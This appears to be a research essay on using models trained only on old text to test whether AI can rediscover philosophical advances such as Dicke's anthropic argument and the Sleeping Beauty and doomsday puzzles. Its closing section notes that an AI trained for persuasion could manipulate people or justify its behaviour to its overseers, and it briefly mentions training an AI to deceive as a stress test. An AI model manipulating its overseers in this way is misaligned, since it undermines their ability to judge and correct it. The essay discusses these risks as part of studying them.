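The general idea of a selection effect is much older. Cicero tells of a man who was shown pictures of sailors who had prayed and survived shipwreck, and asked where the pictures of those who had drowned were. Kragh quotes the engineer Samuel Tolver Preston, who wrote in 1879 that we must be in a part of the universe "suited to the conditions of life". Kragh also describes a similar idea from Ludwig Boltzmann in the 1890s. A model with a 1956 cutoff might have read all three, so the rubric should give little credit for saying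 that life needs special conditions unless the model uses that fact to explain why the two numbers agree.

One wrong answer would be easy to mistake for the right one. In 1948 Edward Teller pointed out that if gravity had been stronger in the past, the Sun would have been hotter, perhaps too hot for the early life that we know existed. This argument against Dirac involves life, but only as fossil evidence about the Sun's past temperature. Teller didn't argue that the date of the measurement depends on when observers can exist to make it.

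Carter's paper also supplies a good decoy, a coincidence that can be explained without appealing to observers. The masses of stars all fall within one or two powers of ten of a value fixed by the strength of gravity. This follows from ordinary physics, because a larger cloud of gas breaks up until the pieces are small enough for gas pressure to support them. The physicist Pascual Jordan had thought the coincidence needed a revolutionary explanation. A model that appealed to observers here too would be applying a formula.

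### Sleeping Beauty

The disputed targets need almost no physics. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), the philosopher Adam Elga describes researchers who put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

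One answer is 1/2. You knew the coin was fair and that you would wake up whatever happened, so you learn nothing from waking. The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, they would wake people about 500 times after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of the wakings would follow heads. People who give these answers call themselves halfers and thirders.

The long-run frequency doesn't settle the matter, because a halfer can reply that the question was about the toss, and half of the tosses land heads. Elga therefore argues for 1/3 without using the frequency. When you wake, you could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2).

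1. Suppose someone told you that the coin landed tails. You would be in T1 or T2, and nothing in your experience would favour either, so you should find them equally likely. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).
2. The researchers have to wake you on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin beforehand or wait until Monday night. This shouldn't affect your answer. Suppose they wait.
3. Now suppose someone told you that it is Monday. You would be in H1 or T1, and the researchers would be about to toss a fair coin. You should be 1/2 confident of heads. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).
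4. All three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, so P(H1) = 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 on behalf of the halfers. Lewis accepted the first step but started from the claim that waking gives you no new evidence about the coin. P(H1) is therefore still 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. If you then learn that it is Monday, you rule out T2, and your confidence in heads becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

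Lewis therefore rejected the third step and accepted that you should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Many people find this hard to believe. Elga's answer also has a problem, which he points out. On Sunday you are 1/2 confident of heads but certain that on Monday you will be 1/3 confident, without having learned anything new or become less rational. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle rules this out for a rational person, so Elga concludes that the principle is wrong.

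Some halfers try to avoid both problems. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Nick Bostrom argues that both standard positions are mistaken and defends a hybrid in which your confidence in heads is 1/2 when you wake and stays 1/2 after you learn that it is Monday. This seems to break the usual rule for updating on evidence, though Bostrom argues that it doesn't.

The dispute continues. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) offers a new argument for 1/3, in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day, and hopes to end the halfer view. Of 429 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 28% accepted or leaned towards 1/3, 19% accepted or leaned towards 1/2, and 54% chose neither. Another 702 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

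### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to the human species. Carter presented it in the early 1980s, the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott independently published a version in 1993.

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will, and before considering your own position you think these equally likely. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have been born so far, so you are among the first 200 billion. If the total is 200 billion, this was certain. If it is 200 trillion, only one human in 1,000 is born that early. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total is now

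(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 1,000/1,001 ≈ 99.9%.

You started with even odds and are now almost certain that humanity will end relatively soon, without looking at any evidence about wars, diseases or asteroids.

The calculation relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers, or some suitable group of them. Critics often reply with the self-indication assumption, that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so it gets 1,000 times the weight before you consider your birth rank.

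| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After weighting by number of observers | 1/1,001 | 1,000/1,001 |
| Chance of being among the first 200 billion | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 |
| Final probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The factor of 1,000 for existing at all cancels the factor of 1/1,000 for being born early. This happens for any two totals, provided your birth rank is possible under both.

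The two puzzles have the same structure. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty 1,000 times after tails instead of twice. On waking, Lewis's rule still gives 1/2 for heads, but if Beauty then learns that it is the first day, her confidence in heads rises to 1,000/1,001. This is the doomsday argument with days in place of people. A thirder gives heads only 1/1,001 on waking, and learning that it is the first day raises this to 1/2, as in the table.

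Both assumptions have problems. Self-sampling requires deciding who belongs in the group, and the answer can change if the group includes, say, earlier human species or future AI systems. Against self-indication, Bostrom imagines physicists about to run a cheap experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment anyway.

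### Precursors and cutoffs

Elga's paper appeared in April 2000, but the puzzle is older. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein use the same problem as an example in a 1997 paper, where they give reasons for both answers and don't choose between them.

The main puzzle in that paper is the absent-minded driver, who is on a road with two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver won't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Before setting out, he sees that a plan to turn off would make him take the first exit, so he plans to drive on. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so turning off seems to be worth 2 on average, and his plan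 now looks wrong even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect. In the same issue of the journal, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry analysed a similar problem in a way that, according to Elga, gives 1/3 when applied to Sleeping Beauty.

A model with a 1998 cutoff could therefore have read the puzzle, both answers and a betting argument for one of them. The target would be Elga's own argument, which doesn't depend on bets. A cutoff at the end of 1998 is better than one in 1999, because Elga presented an early version at a conference in 1999 and people debated the problem that year on the newsgroup rec.puzzles. The earliest ChronoGPT model, from 1999, is thus slightly too late. A cutoff before 1997 would make the task harder and more interesting, but economists often circulate papers for years before publishing them, so testers would have to search for drafts.

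For the doomsday argument, the training cutoff should be no later than about 1980. Gott discovered the argument independently, which suggests that an able person could reach it without having read Carter or Leslie. But training text from that period is much harder to get than text from the 1990s.

The tester can state the Sleeping Beauty problem in full without giving much away, because the problem was already in print and the advance was an argument about what to conclude from it. Telling Gettier's story, by contrast, would give away most of his advance.

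### A rubric

A grader who gave credit for answering 1/3 would take sides in an open dispute, so it is better to score four steps separately. Dicke's reply has versions of the same steps, which makes the two kinds of target easier to compare.

| Step | Sleeping Beauty or doomsday | Dicke's reply |
|---|---|---|
| See that self-location needs a rule of inference | Notices that a full description of the experiment, or of human history, doesn't settle how likely you are to be at each point in it | Notices that Dirac treats the present as a random moment |
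| State a rule | Gives a rule that someone else could apply to a new case | Says that observers can measure the age only when conditions allow them to exist |
| Derive its consequences | Calculates the correct probabilities from that rule | Shows that the age must be near a star's lifetime, and so near the other large number |
| Choose among rules | Compares at least two rules and admits a cost of the one it prefers | Prefers this explanation to a change in gravity, and says why |

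Every step of Dicke's reply now has an answer that most physicists would accept, but in the disputed puzzles only the derivation has a fully agreed answer. Halfers and thirders both accept that Lewis's rule gives 2/3 on Monday and that self-indication cancels the doomsday shift. Most of them would also accept that some rule is needed, although a few philosophers think the question about Beauty's confidence is ambiguous or has no answer. Judges can check that a rule is clear without agreeing with it. They have no agreed way to mark the choice between rules, so testers should report that step separately and never give credit for the verdict.

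Suppose a model writes, "Learning that I am awake gives me no evidence about the coin, so I stay at one half. If I learn that it is Monday, I must then go to two thirds, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. I find that strange, but less strange than changing my mind for no reason." The model has stated a rule, correctly derived a consequence and acknowledged that the consequence is strange, so its answer should score highly on a general test of reasoning about self-location. It would not count as rediscovering Elga's argument, which needs his two equalities and a reason for each. The answer "The coin is fair, so one half" gets no credit, because the model hasn't noticed that there is a question about which day it is.

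Testers can change the numbers to see whether a model understands its own rule. If Beauty wakes nine times after tails, a thirder should say the probability of heads is 1/10, and Lewis should say 1/2 on waking and 9/10 on learning that it is the first day. Testers can also use a decoy in which Beauty wakes exactly once either way, on Monday after heads and on Tuesday after tails. Halfers and thirders agree on 1/2 there, so a model that still says 1/3 has probably memorised the number.

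### Is Dicke's reply philosophy or physics?

Dicke was a physicist, and a model can't complete his argument without knowing some astrophysics. The hardest part is estimating the lifetime of a star. Carter starts with the mass at which gas pressure can support a star, estimates how quickly light escapes by scattering off electrons, and divides the available energy, which is only about 1% of the star's mass, by that rate. A model that couldn't do this might still see what was wrong with Dirac's reasoning, but a single score for the whole argument wouldn't show it.

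The step that Dirac missed seems more philosophical. He tacitly assumed that the present is a typical moment, and Dicke noticed the assumption and saw why it was false. Gettier did something similar with the definition of knowledge. The first row of the rubric isolates this step, and testers can isolate it further by supplying the physics. The prompt could list a dozen facts about the universe, including the lifetime of stars and the origin of carbon, and then describe Dirac's inference. Most of the facts should be irrelevant, because a prompt that mentioned only stars and carbon would nearly give away the answer.

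Testers could also give the model a selection problem that involves no physics. For example, a historian asks the oldest families in a town how their ancestors fared in a plague, finds that nearly all of them survived, and concludes that the plague was mild. If a model identifies this mistake but misses Dirac's even when given the physics, it can recognize selection effects but doesn't apply them to its own place in time. The same was largely true of Cicero's readers, and of Dicke in early 1957.

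## What would success or failure show?

Suppose a model with a 1956 cutoff explains Dirac's coincidence as Dicke did, or one with a 1962 cutoff invents a case like Gettier's. It would be tempting to conclude that the model can advance philosophy. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The answer did not leak into the model's training data.
2. The hints in the prompt did not do most of the work.
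3. Reaching the target took philosophical skill.
4. That skill carries over to other philosophical problems.
5. It carries over even to problems that nobody has solved.

If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The conclusion might be true even if one of the claims is false, since a model that had read Gettier's paper could still be a good philosopher. But the test would then be much weaker evidence for the conclusion.

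### From one success to new philosophy

Nobody can prove that a short argument is absent from hundreds of billions of tokens of training data. Testing the model's knowledge of earlier philosophy can't rule out a leak, because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a correct answer about something before the cutoff can come from a source written after it. A model with a 1962 cutoff that can explain Ayer's definition of knowledge may have learned it from a 1970s textbook that also discusses Gettier. Testers can respond by having the same model attempt several targets, such as Gettier's refutation, Foot's pair of cases and Kripke's distinction, because one stray epistemology textbook would be unlikely to contain all three.

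Even without a leak, the choice of topic gives the model a hint, because the tester knows that the topic led to an advance. A philosopher in 1962 had no such hint and might have worked on perception or free will instead. The hint is probably small for Gettier's argument, because many philosophers were already writing about knowledge and hadn't found it. It is bigger for Dicke's reply, because few physicists were thinking about Dirac's numbers.

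A model might also reach the target without understanding it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of 951 criticisms of positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety, about half of them written by AI. The paper reports that models sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, then showed in the next few sentences that they hadn't understood it. Human philosophers also find things by trial and error, so a lucky start doesn't disqualify a model. But a philosopher has to recognise which attempt worked, and follow-up questions can test whether the model does.

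The same study gives some reason to doubt that the skill would carry over. Having models write out long reasoning before they answer helps a lot in mathematics and programming, but it made little difference to how well they judged philosophical criticisms, and sometimes made their judgements worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophy. Similarly, a model that is good at finding counterexamples to definitions could be poor at comparing moral theories.

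However, models that were more capable in general did judge better. The study measured how often a model ranked two criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had scored further apart. This weighted error was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.146 for the older GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing. So some general abilities seem to help with philosophy, even if extra mathematics practice doesn't.

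The fifth claim is the hardest to support. Past advances were by definition within human reach, and many were close to being found. For example, Meacham and Dai proposed similar solutions to the same kind of problem within three months of each other. People as able as those who made the past advances have spent much longer on the problems that remain, such as free will and the relation between mind and body, without solving them. A model could match a good philosopher of 1962 and make no more progress on these problems than philosophers have.

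But as far as English-language epistemologists knew, Gettier's problem was also unsolved in 1962. People will presumably make many advances of about that size over the next few decades, and a model that could make them sooner would be useful. Success on several targets would be decent evidence that a model could do this, but very little evidence that it could settle a question that has been open since Plato.

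### How much should one result change our minds?

Call a model "able" if it has philosophical skill that carries over to other problems of roughly the same difficulty. Suppose that before the test we think there is a 30% chance that a model is able. Suppose also that an able model would pass 40% of the time, and that a model without the skill would pass 15% of the time, through leaks, hints or luck. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is able becomes

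- **after a success:** (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.12/0.225 ≈ 53%
- **after a failure:** (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.18/0.775 ≈ 23%

If a model succeeds, it is slightly more likely than not to have philosophical ability. A failure barely changes the estimated probability that it has this ability, because models that have it also fail more than half the time.

To see the effect of leakage, suppose the answer has a 10% chance of leaking, and that any model passes if it leaks. Without a leak, able models pass one time in three and the others one time in 18. These assumptions give the same pass rates as before, 40% and 15%, and we can now vary the chance of a leak.

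| Chance of a leak | Able models pass | Other models pass | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 6% | 72% | 23% |
| 5% | 37% | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| 10% | 40% | 15% | 53% | 23% |
| 30% | 53% | 34% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% | 35% | 23% |

If the chance of a leak is 50%, a success is almost no evidence of philosophical ability. The last column doesn't change because, on these assumptions, a model that fails can't have seen the answer in training. Preventing leaks therefore makes successes more informative but doesn't change how informative failures are.

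To learn more from a failure, testers need targets that an able model would usually reach. If able models passed two times in three without a leak, and the chance of a leak stayed at 10%, a failure would lower the estimate to 13% and a success would raise it to 67%. Failures would then be much more informative, but successes would still be slightly less informative than if testers stopped the leaks.

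Repeating the test helps if the results are independent. With the original figures, two successes on different targets would then raise the estimate to about 75%. But the results might not be independent, because a filter that let one misdated philosophy journal into the training data probably let in others.

The researcher Carl Shulman describes a related difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The big developments in history provide a limited number of independent test cases, and training on one can spoil another. If developers adjust a model until it correctly predicts quantum mechanics, they also shift its beliefs about whether nuclear weapons exist. Likewise, rewarding a model for finding Gettier's case would make it more likely to look for counterexamples on every later test.

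### Why failure is ambiguous

The models that could be tested fairly are weak, because the strong ones were trained on the advances they would have to rediscover. Underwood and colleagues found that even the conversational version of talkie scored only 22.6 on the questions in *Chronologic* that test knowledge of the past. Two modern models scored higher: Qwen2.5 7B, which is about half talkie's size, scored 25.5, and Kimi K3 scored 94.4. If talkie failed to find Gettier's argument, hardly anyone would conclude that language models can't do philosophy.

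talkie may also know more than it can express. Underwood and colleagues ran a second comparison in which the models didn't have to write anything, and measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answers. talkie's base version, which has had no conversational training, came first in every category. Part of the reason is that the correct answers were in old-fashioned prose, which modern models find improbable. Still, this suggests that a vintage model could find a good argument more plausible than its rivals and be unable to write it out.

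The way testers ask questions can affect modern models' results too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) responds to earlier findings that models reason poorly about moral problems. It reports that under better conditions, even some smaller models do well on the four abilities it counts as part of moral reasoning. An able vintage model might fail because nobody had found the right prompt, but trying hundreds of prompts would increase the risk of a false success.

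Some people would also say that failing the test wouldn't show that a model is bad at philosophy, because the test measures the wrong thing. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clear up confusions in how people use language rather than build theories. Current models are already good at clarifying and criticising writing, so someone who agrees with Wittgenstein might think these models are close to being good philosophers, even if they never produce a new argument.

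### Could a trend across model sizes help?

If larger vintage models needed fewer hints than smaller ones, that would suggest the small models failed because they were small. If size made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because mathematical ability stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes before it rose, and philosophical ability might do the same.

The supply of old text limits how large a vintage model testers can train. Levine and colleagues think they could collect a trillion or so tokens, which at talkie's ratio of text to parameters would be enough for a model with about 50 billion parameters. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so this model would take about 15 times as much as talkie. Evans put the training text for a state-of-the-art model in 2024 at 50 trillion words. Testers would therefore have to extrapolate the trend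 far beyond their largest vintage model to say anything about the strongest systems.

Modern twins might narrow the gap. Testers could train a vintage model and a modern twin at each of several sizes, then give both philosophical tasks that don't depend on recent writing, such as judging objections to an argument by David Hume. Plotting the scores by size would give a curve for each type of model. Testers could find where the strongest current models fall on the twins' curve, then read off the corresponding point on the vintage curve. This would estimate how well a model as capable as today's best would do if it had read only old text.

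The estimate assumes that the relation between the two curves stays the same at sizes nobody has tried. It also ignores later training, which developers of the strongest models do on a far larger scale than Levine and colleagues did for talkie. So a trend could make it more or less plausible that a much larger vintage model would succeed, but researchers would still have to train one to find out.

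### Ability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do good philosophy, meaning philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, from the disposition to do it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability by default. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their ideas to a new case, but it might not reason that way itself when deciding what to do.

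A rediscovery test mostly measures ability, because the tester asks a philosophical question and the model knows that it should answer. In ordinary use, an AI system writing an advertising campaign might have to notice for itself that a question about honesty had come up. A model could find Gettier's counterexample on request and still apply a crude definition of honesty in its work. On Carlsmith's view, whether a model will use its ability unprompted is the more worrying half of the problem, and even a perfect rediscovery test would not measure it. But he allows that timing matters, because people may want AI help with philosophy before the ability arrives by default, and a rediscovery test could show whether the ability had arrived.

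A model can also fail because of its disposition. Most writers in 1962 did not attack the usual definition of knowledge, so a model trained to imitate them might repeat the typical opinion of its time even if it could find the flaw. Later training can make this worse. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training models to please users could harm their judgement, and that safety training could make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do. The prompt that invites the model to find a flaw in a popular view partly deals with this, because the tester is then asking for disagreement.

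### Having a good idea and recognising one

A model's ability to tell its good ideas from its bad ones matters more for new problems than for old ones, because judges can pick a known advance out of a long list of objections, but nobody can do that for an advance that hasn't happened yet.

Cooper and colleagues give an example of a model failing to recognise a bad idea. Philosophers often say that you can't derive a claim about what someone ought to do from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset tries to do so:

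1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better criticism is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three human raters scored the first criticism 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating".

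This was one of that model's biggest mistakes, and the average gap was much smaller. Cooper did most of the rating, but Oesterheld also rated 209 of the criticisms. On those, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208, on a combined measure where 0 is perfect agreement. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

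Opinions about more recent models vary. AI companies have paid Daniel Greco, a philosopher at Yale, to look for errors in their models. In Leiter Reports' *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026), he says that finding one now takes hours of expert work and usually a misleading prompt. Greco asked a model what problems would face someone who accepted both a certain theory of the mind and a design argument for God's existence. Philosophers rarely discuss the two together, so the model couldn't just summarise existing discussions. Greco thought its answer was better than his graduate students would give.

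Several people who replied were less impressed. One said that a model can find tensions between ideas but can't produce an outline for a good epistemology paper. Another had given a model several of his own papers and asked for a new one in the same style. The results were poor, and he thought the model lacked a sense of which problems matter. Greco chose the question about God and the mind himself, so a model could answer it well without that sense. The first rung of the hint ladder, where the model has to choose a view to criticise, would test for it more directly.

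### What other evidence is there?

Some alternatives use the strongest current models, which avoids the biggest weakness of vintage models. One is the first AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Entrants could submit up to three original essays, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include Chalmers, Greco and Easwaran, and first prize is $3,000.

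Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) is ambivalent about the contest, praising the judges but noting that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. The rules also allow some human guidance. An entrant who generated a thousand essays and chose the best would have contributed much of the judgement, although the methodology reports should reveal this. The judges are choosing the best of the entries, so a winning essay need not be as good as a typical journal article. If several judges said that an essay had changed their minds, that would be stronger evidence than the prize.

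It may become hard to get experts to read AI-written philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that authorship matters to readers with limited time, even though it doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. An expert's choice of words gives them a reason to take an argument seriously, and they lack that reason when an AI wrote the argument and the expert only approved it afterwards. A model's good record on rediscovery tests might partly make up for this.

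Another option is what Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. If separately trained models converged on the same answers, that would suggest they were finding the truth.

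The plan works only if each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. A reader replying to the Forethought newsletter asked why anyone should believe this. The ratings collected by Cooper and colleagues give the plan some support when the graders are human. After long discussions of 52 criticisms, the raters still disagreed strongly about only three. But if AI graders share a blind spot, like the one about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, they could pass it on to the next generation. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case the plan would never settle which of them is right.

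### Shulman's plan

Shulman proposes finding out which ways of reasoning work on questions with known answers, then using them on philosophy. In the interview, the plan goes roughly like this:

1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other side.
2. Train AI systems to follow different sets of rules and see which sets give the best answers where people can check.
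3. Prefer a small, simple set, so that nobody can hide the answers they want inside the rules.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen them until it can't.
5. Test the rules on hard questions from the past. For example, could a system with only the data available in 1900 have forecast quantum mechanics?
6. Apply the rules that survive to philosophy.

Shulman's evidence that simple rules can make a large difference comes from science. Only about half of the results in leading journals hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Some journals now accept or reject studies before the results are known, and Shulman says the studies accepted this way hold up about as often as they should.

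The fifth step is a rediscovery test in science. The sixth assumes that the same kind of reasoning works in philosophy, which Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges might be false. Scientists mostly look for simple theories that fit the data, whereas in ethics it may be more important to start with the right intuitions. The finding that practice at mathematics and code barely helps models judge philosophical arguments is weak evidence against the plan. However, Shulman wants to transfer explicit rules, which might generalise better than habits picked up in training.

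In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone suggested also checking the systems on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident of. Rediscovery tests in philosophy could supply those questions. The reader who had raised the original objection replied that this isn't enough, because we should also ask whether the rules seem plausible in their own right. Carlsmith similarly worries that researchers can learn where philosophers reached a consensus without learning whether the consensus was right.

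### Proofs in ethics

Proofs are the easiest part of philosophy to check, so someone asked Claude for new impossibility theorems in three separate sessions. All three proofs passed a quick check for errors, but none was very interesting.

The first said that being uncertain which moral theory is true does not get around Arrhenius's theorem about populations. A critic pointed out that this is fairly obvious, because the theorem applies to any ranking of populations, including one that takes uncertainty into account. Claude had also added an axiom that the proof never used. Claude nearly admitted this, then defended the axiom, and finally conceded that the result held without it.

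The conclusion of the second proof followed solely from how one of the values was defined. The third proof showed that five reasonable conditions on how an AI system should behave can't all hold, but this result was a special case of Sen's theorem about liberalism, as Claude itself noted.

These were a few casual attempts with one model, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do with more effort. But they do show that a proof checker would not have helped much, because the problem with the proofs was that nobody needed them. Sen's achievement was mostly in choosing conditions worth proving something about, so a model with a 1969 cutoff that arrived at those conditions would have shown the ability that was missing here.

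### The contrast with mathematics

AI advanced mathematics in 2026, so a rediscovery test isn't needed to show that it can. One of its results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is easy to check. The conjecture says, roughly, that a set of polynomial formulas can always be reversed if their Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from them, is a nonzero constant. To confirm a counterexample, a reader checks that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the formulas send two different points to the same place. The result of this check doesn't depend on what the model had read or how many attempts failed first.

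Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* groups mathematics with physics and biology, where people have strong methods for evaluating new work. It classes philosophy as "conceptual research", which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it, and where they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems behave as they move from tasks people can check well to tasks they can't. Rediscovery tests in philosophy would fall in between, because people have already judged the withheld advance but must still judge whether an answer matches it.

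The results in mathematics are evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read, which is one reason for pessimism about their ability to do philosophy. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model can judge an argument that nobody knows how to check.

### Training for persuasion

If developers had a good test of philosophical ability, they would probably want to train on it. When human graders reward arguments that convince them, training favours those arguments whether or not they are sound. In mathematics, a convincing but wrong proof fails when somebody checks it, but in philosophy, a more persuasive model could lead many people to accept a false view. An AI system with bad aims could also use this skill to justify its behaviour to its overseers.

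Carlsmith thinks manipulation is one of the few philosophical problems that can't wait and where mistakes could be catastrophic. An AI system might be able to tell that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the system presents it. The system can't find out which presentation is fair just by asking, because the same problem would arise with that question.

Training on rediscovery targets should be somewhat safer than training on graders' general impressions, because the model gets credit for specific steps in an argument rather than for winning the grader over. But it would use up the targets, and good ones are scarce.

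Developers could check whether they were teaching persuasion by having the model argue, before and after training, for some views that philosophers later accepted and some that they later abandoned, such as the positivists' verification requirement. Readers who didn't know the history would rate how convincing each argument was. If training raised the ratings as much for the abandoned views as for the accepted ones, the model would probably be getting better at persuasion rather than philosophy.
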